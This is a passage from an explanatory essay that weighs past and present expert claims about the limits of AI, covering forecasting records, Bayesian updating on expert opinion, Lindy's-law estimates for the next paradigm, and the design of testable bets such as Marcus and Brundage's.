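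If the author was well calibrated, about four of the 80% tasks and one of the 20% tasks should be done by the end of the year. By mid-August, three of the 80% tasks and one of the 20% tasks were already done. If no more were completed, the Brier score would be 0.22, slightly better than answering 50% every time. One more success among the 80% tasks would improve it to 0.16, the score a well-calibrated forecaster should expect from these probabilities. With only ten tasks, though, a score like this could easily be due to luck.

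The author estimated that AI was reaching such milestones 30% to 50% faster than predicted, with mathematics furthest ahead. The verdict on the journal paper is open to dispute, because several people doubted that AI could explain its proofs well enough to write the paper by itself. Nobody doubted the verdict on the wedding. Planning one takes months of dealing with venues, caterers and guests, and a mistake in one booking can spoil the others. The author also noted that for their predictions people tend to pick tasks that are easy to specify, and that such tasks are easier than most for AI.

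### Why the results conflict

Four in five of the optimists' forecasts in the AI Forecast Ledger failed. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found AI company leaders only slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. Some of the conflict arises because the Ledger and Todd treat late successes differently. Todd found that things company leaders expected in six months typically took six to 18. A list with strict deadlines counts most of these as failures, while someone measuring the speed of progress would call them near misses. The Ledger also includes only bold predictions, and one of them, Hinton's, dates from 2016.

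Armstrong and colleagues found that experts' predictions in the databases were no more consistent than anyone else's, but in tournament forecasts made in 2022, experts beat the superforecasters on AI. The difference may be due to what they were predicting. The earlier experts were predicting human-level AI, which nobody had seen and few could define, whereas those in 2022 were predicting scores on existing tests. They could follow every new result, and that kind of feedback improves expert judgement.

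The poor forecasts from 2022 also covered a longer period, up to three years, in which ChatGPT and models that reason at length arrived. The good forecasts for 2025 covered one year, and many of the forecasters had just seen o3's results. These forecasters were also enthusiasts, who are likely to forecast well when AI improves quickly and badly when it stalls.

Forecasts for distant dates depend even more on who is asked. Half of the enthusiasts expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected AI to outperform people at non-physical work alone, which should be easier, around 2050. We can't tell which group is right from their short-term records, because accuracy about next year's benchmarks has so far been little help in predicting accuracy about later decades.

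Brooks's good record is compatible with this, because he mostly predicted when companies would deploy machines on streets and in homes, where progress has been slower than enthusiasts hoped. The 2022 forecasters also overestimated technologies that people have to build and install, even though they underestimated AI on tests that a computer can mark.

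## How much weight a present claim deserves

As of December 2026, experts are still making claims about the limits of AI systems, and nobody can check most of them yet. The record of earlier claims should help readers decide how much to believe the new ones, but people draw conflicting lessons from it.

### Competing lessons from the record

Former sceptics make the best case that claims about AI's limits have failed too often for new ones to deserve much weight. In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews attended a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and came away fearing that speculation about AI would distract its members from helping the poor. He wrote an article saying so, which he now calls an obvious mistake in *The AI people have been right a lot*. He had assumed that if AI was about to matter, computer scientists would be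 issuing joint warnings and insurers preparing for a shock. He had also distrusted any argument that needed several leaps of imagination. Such rules of thumb usually protect people from nonsense, but here they led him to dismiss people who were right about how important AI would become.

Matthews now works for a funder of AI safety research, and the people he names made career bets that paid off. As a counterexample, he mentions the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists whose speculation went badly wrong. In *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson describes a similar change of mind. After he began to take language models seriously, people ridiculed him for not seeing that GPT-3 was no different from ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s. Luu suggests that if something is already happening, people who say it can never happen are probably wrong, a modest rule that would have caught some of these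 errors.

Most of the recent failures, though, happened because language models improved faster than almost anyone expected. Since they share that cause, they are closer to one large failure than to dozens of independent ones.

Other people stress that critics were usually right about the systems they were assessing. SHRDLU never worked outside its simulated world of blocks, and Watson never became good at recommending cancer treatments. For many decisions, only claims about the current system matter. The MD Anderson Cancer Center could have saved much of the $62 million it spent on its Watson project by listening to a critic of Watson, even one who was wrong about everything AI would do in the following decade.

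On this view, optimists have the worse record. Elon Musk wrongly forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Marcus publicly disagreed in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, and an investor offered to raise the stakes of a bet to $10 million. *2025 in AI predictions* lists other failures, including Victor Taelin's offer to bet up to $100,000 that his company's system would be a general intelligence by the end of 2025, by which he meant that it could prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could.

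But some of the optimists' errors were small. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. None did, so his squared error is 0.36, but an AI system solved one in September 2026, less than a year after his deadline. The more cautious expert panel that forecast the same achievement in autumn 2025 gave it about a 20% chance by 2030. If the prize's sponsors accept a solution by then, the panel's squared error will be about 0.64, larger than McLau's.

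A more sceptical reader can conclude that the record gives no usable failure rate. Fisher and Severini argue in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) that disputes about general AI depend heavily on assumptions that technical knowledge can't settle, such as which stretch of history to extrapolate from. Their oldest example is the historian Henry Adams, who generalised from the growth of coal production to a law of accelerating progress. In 1909 he predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

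How much weight a present claim deserves also depends on the *reference class*, the set of past cases used to estimate how often such claims are right. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, deBoer compares people who expect AI to transform everything with those who predicted the end of the world, all of whom have been wrong so far. Matthews compares the same people with those he met in 2015, many of whom were right. Both comparisons are defensible, but they lead to opposite conclusions.

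The month in which a claim was made matters too. 80,000 Hours' *what the hell happened with agi timelines* describes how people expected general AI sooner after OpenAI's first reasoning models, pushed their estimates back during 2025, and in early 2026 began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion. AI improved fairly steadily throughout this period. Expert claims collected in mid-2025 would have differed from those collected six months later.

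The argument against using a single rate for how often claims about AI's limits hold up is the strongest of these, because nobody has a complete list of such claims. A reader can still work out how a biased list would distort the rate, and how much one more expert's opinion should change a belief.

### What memory does to a failure rate

In an example with invented numbers, experts make 100 limit claims with dates, of which 40 fail and 60 hold. People enjoy retelling failures, so they remember 36 of the claims that failed but only 12 of those that held. Failures then make up 75% of the 48 remembered claims. Someone who knew only those 48 would think that experts are usually wrong about limits, although most of their claims held.

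In this example, memory multiplies the odds of failure by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, so true odds of 40 to 60 are remembered as 3 to 1. A reader who knew the multiplier could divide the remembered odds by it to recover the true odds, but nobody has measured it for real claims.

The same correction would improve the optimists' record. In the AI Forecast Ledger, which logs the most prominent predictions, four of the five settled forecasts had failed. If optimists' failures were also 4.5 times as likely as their successes to be listed, their true failure rate would be about 47%. Prominent forecasts are probably also bolder than average, and so more likely to fail.

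Selection also makes open claims look stronger than they are. Experts usually stop repeating a claim once a system has passed the limit it described, so the claims in circulation are the ones that have survived. Survival is weak evidence for a recent claim, because there has been little time for a system to prove it wrong.

### What one more expert's opinion adds

Suppose you start out 75% confident that some limit will stand for five years. Then you hear an expert assert it. Suppose also that experts assert such limits in 80% of the cases where the limit stands and in 50% of the cases where it falls. These numbers are invented too. The probability that the limit stands is now

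$$\frac{0.75 \times 0.8}{0.75 \times 0.8 + 0.25 \times 0.5} \approx 0.83$$

The expert's claim has raised your confidence from 75% to about 83%. It is evidence only to the extent that the expert would be less likely to make it if it were false. If experts asserted such limits equally often whether or not the limits were real, your confidence would stay at 75%, however eminent they were.

The starting estimate affects the result more than the expert's claim does. Someone who begins at 40% ends at about 52% after hearing the same claim. The two people still differ by about 30 points because they began with different reference classes.

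Agreement among several experts is weaker evidence than it seems. If three experts reached their views independently, their agreement would raise the first person's estimate from 75% to about 92%. But experts read the same papers and talk to each other, and an opinion that merely follows another adds no evidence. The swings in mood of 2025 and 2026 suggest that many experts change their minds together.

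A claim deserves little extra weight when the same person repeats it. Yann LeCun has said since 2022 that language models cannot reach human-level intelligence, and he now runs a company that depends on an alternative. He would very likely say it again next month whether or not it was true. The same goes for the head of a language-model company who says that its products will soon do everything. In both cases, a reader learns more from the speaker's reasons than from the claim itself.

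### Claims that are live in late 2026

LeCun left Meta to build *world models* at his company AMI Labs. These systems learn to predict what actions will do in the physical world. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he considers language models a dead end. In October he said in Seoul that AI's next breakthrough will come from world models, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). Marcus also thinks language models are not enough, but he wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbolic models.

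Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, said in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models imitate people instead of learning from the results of their own actions, and so cannot keep learning on the job. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review in June 2026, Melanie Mitchell, a scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued that the models' abilities are "jagged", meaning that they do very well on some problems and fail surprisingly on similar ones.

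Many researchers share some of these doubts. In March 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About three quarters thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence.

The table lists each claim in a testable form. Most of the people who made these claims did not say what result would refute them, so the last column gives suggested results.

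| Claim | Scope | Horizon | Mechanism | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on text alone will never produce human-level AI (LeCun) | Method: text only | Never | Text leaves out most of what people learn from the physical world | A model trained only on text that plans unfamiliar physical tasks as well as adults do from the same written description |
| The next breakthrough will not come from language models (LeCun) | Method | None | The real world is much less predictable than text | A robot run mainly by a language model that learns new household jobs about as fast as a person |
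| General AI needs neural networks combined with symbolic models (Marcus) | Method | None, though a related bet ends in 2027 | Networks alone reason unreliably in unfamiliar situations | A system without built-in symbolic models that passes a broad, agreed set of open-ended tasks |
| Scaling current approaches is unlikely to suffice (AAAI respondents) | Method, as of about 2025 | None | Varies | A larger system of the same kind that meets an agreed definition of general intelligence |
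| Language models cannot keep learning on the job (Sutton) | Method | None | They learn to imitate text, and their values stay fixed in use | Lasting improvement at a job from experience, without retraining by the developer |
| Language models' understanding is patchy (Mitchell) | Current systems | The present | They learn passively from text, without a body or aims of their own | Results on altered and reworded problems as steady as people's |

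### What LeCun's arithmetic supports

LeCun backs his claim about text with a calculation, which IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reported on 30 November. Nearly all the public text on the internet comes to 20 or 30 trillion tokens. At three bytes each, that is 60 to 90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds to 100. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he estimates that 2 megabytes per second reach the brain through the optic nerves. The child has therefore taken in

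$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2 \text{ MB} \approx 115 \text{ TB}$$

These totals are about equal, so they can't show by themselves that language models have too little data. LeCun's conclusion also needs the premise that sight provides information that text leaves out, and counting bytes doesn't test that premise. A child who stares at a wall receives megabytes of visual data and learns almost nothing from it, while the text of a physics course fits into a few megabytes. Children who are born blind receive none of this visual data and still develop human intelligence, although they have touch, hearing and movement, which a text-only model lacks.

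In 2022 LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone would fail "even if trained from now until the heat death of the universe". The claim doesn't cover systems that also train on images, so it is weak evidence about the leading models, which do.

His claim in Seoul covers more systems and is less precise. He pointed to real gaps, noting that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours, yet nobody has built a car that can drive itself anywhere or a robot that can do jobs without any training. He accepted that language models excel at programming and mathematics, which he attributes to the sequences involved being predictable. He offered that explanation after the successes, so it would be more convincing if he used it to predict which abilities language models will still lack in 2030.

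IT之家 connects LeCun's view with a paper by Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind, who argues that language models lack the creative leaps of human genius. Zahavy proposes letting AI systems run and act in simulations to develop physical intuition before they derive formulas or write code. "Creative leap" is too vague to test on its own, but researchers could test his proposal by giving the same model the same open scientific problems with and without a simulator.

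LeCun, Marcus and Sutton each think language models lack a different ingredient. Their shared conclusion, that language models alone won't become general, is true if any one of them is right, so it is more plausible than any single diagnosis but also harder to refute. If a company trained one network on text, video and robots' experience and it became much more general, LeCun could call it a world model, while its makers might call it a language model with extra data. Sutton could point to the part that learned from experience. To make their conclusion testable, they would need to say now which systems would count against it.

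The AAAI survey has the same weakness. Reasoning models were very new when it appeared, so a respondent could have counted reinforcement learning on long reasoning as either a current approach or a departure from current approaches. The 76% is also the share of respondents who held the view, not the probability that they are right. We would need to know how often an approach succeeds after a large majority of researchers has doubted it to judge how much the result adds. The surveys and tournaments of 2022 show that researchers can collectively underestimate language models by a wide margin, so the AAAI result deserves some weight, but less than the size of the majority suggests.

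### Learning on the job

A new employee makes fewer mistakes in the tenth week than in the first. But a language model's parameters normally don't change while people use it, so it starts each new job where it started the last one unless someone gives it notes. This is why GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage on the Hendrycks scale.

Models can learn within a task, however. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games on ARC-AGI-3 and then played them efficiently, provided the software preserved its earlier reasoning. The claim that language models cannot learn from experience is therefore false as stated. It is not yet known whether they can build skill over months, as people do, when the experience no longer fits into the text they can handle at once.

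It is also unclear whether developers can't build models that keep learning on the job or haven't had much reason to. A model that learned separately at every company would need a separate copy for each one, and the companies would have to start again or transfer what it had learned whenever a better model came out. Developers who release new models every few months may find it cheaper to train the next one. These reasons could explain why products lack the ability even if the method could supply it.

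A fair test would compare two copies of a model after one has spent three months at a company with unusual software and habits. The other copy would get a written handover about as long as one a departing employee might leave. If the experienced copy then did clearly better on new tasks, without the developer retraining it and without forgetting its older skills, that would refute Sutton's claim in its broad form. If its advantage came entirely from searching an archive of notes, he could still say that the network itself had learned nothing. So whoever makes the claim should decide beforehand whether the archive counts as part of the system.

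### Patchy understanding

Mitchell's best example comes from a study at Apple. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The size of the kiwis is irrelevant, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88, or 190. A solver who mistakenly subtracts the 5 smaller kiwis gets 185. All the models the researchers tested did substantially worse on problems with irrelevant remarks like this one than on the original versions.

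She gives other reasons to distrust good scores. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming questions from before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. A network that judged skin lesions accurately turned out to rely partly on rulers, because doctors had often placed one beside a malignant lesion before photographing it. In both cases the score overstated what the system could do on new problems.

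Ilya Sutskever, who has been optimistic about text prediction, agrees that the weakness is serious. In late 2025 he said that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called this "very fundamental". His agreement is stronger evidence than another statement from a lifelong critic, who would be more likely than he is to say this even if it were false.

Much of Mitchell's evidence is about older models, so it can't show how patchy the best systems of December 2026 are. But OpenAI's own figures support the general description, because its coding agents succeed far more often at monitoring training than at writing code to serve models.

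A model's abilities can stay uneven while they all improve. Suppose a model scores 95% on one kind of problem and 40% on a similar one, and its successor scores 99% and 80%. The successor is still uneven, but the weaker score has doubled. A model could remain uneven for decades and still become better than most people at most work. Mitchell mainly describes present systems, and a reader who takes her description as a prediction is adding a time frame she did not give. To turn it into a claim about limits, someone would have to state a minimum failure rate for future models, such as "in 2029, the best model will still fail at least one in ten primary-school problems when we add an irrelevant sentence".

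Patchy performance matters a great deal to anyone deciding whether to rely on a model today. Mitchell points out that jobs are more than collections of separate tasks, because workers have to see how the tasks affect one another and adapt when something changes. A model that does nine parts of a job very well but fails unpredictably at the tenth still needs someone to supervise the whole job.

### Whether a missing paradigm buys time

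LeCun and Marcus claim that language models can't become general, and people often infer that general AI must be far away. Scott Alexander disputes this inference in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), arguing that even if the claim is right, researchers might soon find something that can become general.

His argument uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted for a certain time will probably last about as long again. Suppose the last breakthrough came $t_0$ years ago. If today is a random moment in the gap between that breakthrough and the next one, the chance that the next comes within $t$ years is

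$$P = \frac{t}{t + t_0}$$

To see why, suppose the gap lasts 12 years. After nine years, three-quarters of it has passed and three years remain. A random moment falls in the last quarter of a gap 25% of the time, whatever the gap's length. So nine years after the last breakthrough, there is a 25% chance that the next one is at most three years away.

Alexander dates the transformer to 2017, which gives a 25% chance of another advance that large within three years and a 50% chance within nine. If general AI needs an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% in a little over five years. He notes that many people who expect language models to be enough also think general AI will take about three to five years.

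The result depends heavily on which breakthrough starts the clock. These are the figures for the dates on Alexander's own list:

| Last comparable breakthrough | Years ago | Chance of another within 3 years | Within 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 | 2 | 60% | 82% |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback, 2022 | 4 | 43% | 69% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 25% | 50% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 16% | 36% |
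| Networks with several layers, 1967 | 59 | 5% | 13% |

Alexander chose 2017 because LeCun and Marcus usually say the field went wrong with language models. But LeCun expects the solution to come from within deep learning, while Marcus wants to add something from outside it. Marcus could reasonably say the missing idea is at least as large as deep learning, which would lower the three-year figure to 16%. Someone who thinks reasoning models were a new paradigm would raise it to 60%.

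The rule assumes that we know only how long ago the last breakthrough was. People tend to discuss breakthroughs soon after one has happened, when the rule gives the highest probability that another will soon follow. In 2011, a year after Alexander's date for deep learning, it gave a 75% chance of an equally large advance within three years. The transformer came six years later. A forecaster who used the rule every day of the gap would have found it well calibrated overall, but people don't ask at random times.

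Another estimate assumes that breakthroughs arrive at random at a constant average rate. The gaps between 1967, 2010 and 2017 were 43 and seven years, an average of 25, so the chance of a breakthrough within three years would be 11%. But two gaps are far too few to establish a rate, and the field now has many more researchers and much more money than in 1967. Alexander thinks these changes, along with help from AI itself, will make the next paradigm arrive sooner than the rule predicts. A sceptic can reply that the easy discoveries have already been made, but Alexander answers that in practice growth in the number of researchers roughly cancels this out.

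The rule estimates when researchers will make another advance as large as the transformer, but that advance may not be the one that general AI requires. If it had a one-in-three chance of being enough, the 25% figure would fall to about 8%.

A breakthrough might also take time to exploit. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer. Alexander attributes most of that delay to building larger models, and thinks companies could now give a new method enough computing power immediately. This is plausible for a method that learns from existing data, but one that needed millions of hours of robots handling objects would have to wait for someone to build the robots. If the delay were two years, general AI within three years would require a breakthrough in the next year, which has a 10% chance under the rule.

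Alexander also expects companies to keep enlarging language models for as long as this works, then try the alternatives that researchers already have. He thinks progress would stall for only a few months. Recent history partly supports him, since reinforcement learning on reasoning was ready when GPT-4.5's extra size brought disappointing gains. But researchers knew after 1969 that single-layer networks were too limited, and it still took 17 years for backpropagation to become the accepted way to train deeper ones.

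His argument rebuts the claim that general AI is too remote to think about because it needs a new paradigm, but it doesn't show that the delay would be short. By the same rule, there is a 50% chance that nothing comparable to the transformer will arrive in the next nine years, and a 10% chance that the wait will be longer than 81 years.

### Making claims that can fail

A claim that AI has a limit should specify a scope, a date and, in advance, a result that would refute it. The scope should be precise because "language models" might mean networks trained only on text, or might also include systems that use images, reinforcement learning, tools and stored notes. A claim about all of these is much bolder than a claim about text prediction, so readers should know which one the expert is defending.

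Experts who say "never" should instead give a date and a probability. LeCun could say, for example, that he is 90% sure that no robot run mainly by a language model will learn ten unfamiliar household jobs from one demonstration each before 2031. He could be wrong about this and still be right that language models will not lead to general AI, but people would learn something from the result.

An unusually careful example is *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* (2022), in which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet at even odds that no more than one of seven milestones would happen by the start of 2026. They defined each milestone in detail. For one milestone, a robot had to wash dishes, unload them and put them away with an error rate below 1%, in less than 120% of the time a person would take. A video counted only if its makers reported how often the robot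 failed.

Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, long before the deadline. Barnett later called the forecasts "quite poor", because anyone who knew the benchmarks could have seen where scores were heading. One milestone was a score above 80% on every part of a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. The forecasts were wrong, but their precise wording let Barnett and Besiroglu recognise the mistake quickly and say so.

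Their offer had another flaw. A bet tests a disagreement only if the two sides give different probabilities to the same event. The offer was a response to a warning that put the chance of extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years at over 30%, but the odds in the version that ran until 2030 made sense only to someone who thought two or more milestones were at least 75% likely. A person could believe the warning and still refuse the bet. Barnett replied that the milestones were much easier than general AI, so anyone who expected general AI should be confident about them.

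Marcus has made himself more accountable than most critics have. In December 2024, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* set out a bet between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, on ten tasks for AI. Brundage will give $20,000 to charity if AI can do fewer than eight of them by the end of 2027, and Marcus will give $2,000 if it can do eight or more. Taken literally, these odds make sense for Brundage only if he is at least 91% confident of winning. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance.

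The bet has sensible rules. Independent judges will decide, and can allow about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of a person's work per task. The tasks can't go to ten unrelated systems, so no one can win with a collection of narrow ones. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without inventing cases and producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code. In September 2026 Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten.

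The pass mark is very high, however. Four of the tasks are at the limit of what the most capable people can do, and AI must manage at least two of them to reach eight. The four are turning published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing a screenplay worthy of an Oscar and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. A win for Brundage would be strong evidence of general intelligence, as both men agreed, but Marcus could win even if AI were as versatile as an ordinary adult. A critic who wants to test a limit on general intelligence should add a lower bar, such as all the tasks that most adults can do, and say what would follow if a system cleared it.

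It also helps if critics write down in advance how they would respond to contrary evidence, much as Carlini committed himself to limits for language models. A critic could promise to withdraw the claim, or lower its stated probability from 90% to 50%, if a particular system passed a particular test.

Optimistic forecasts need the same scrutiny. Mitchell quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in January 2026 that "we might be 6–12 months away" from models that do everything software engineers do. The ability is fairly clear and the period is almost over, but "might" means that no outcome can prove him wrong. OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, so a firm version of the forecast would probably have failed. Sam Altman's statement that AI will replace 40% of jobs by 2030 has a number and a date, but testing it would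 require a definition of when AI has replaced a job. Assuming that an impressive demonstration fills these gaps repeats the first-step fallacy.

The earlier calculation also applies to optimistic claims. Suppose you give an ability a 25% chance of arriving within a year, and then a company leader announces that it will. If leaders make such announcements in 80% of the cases where the ability arrives on time and in 50% of the cases where it doesn't, your estimate should rise to about 35%. If they would make the announcement in either case to attract investors, your estimate should stay at 25%.
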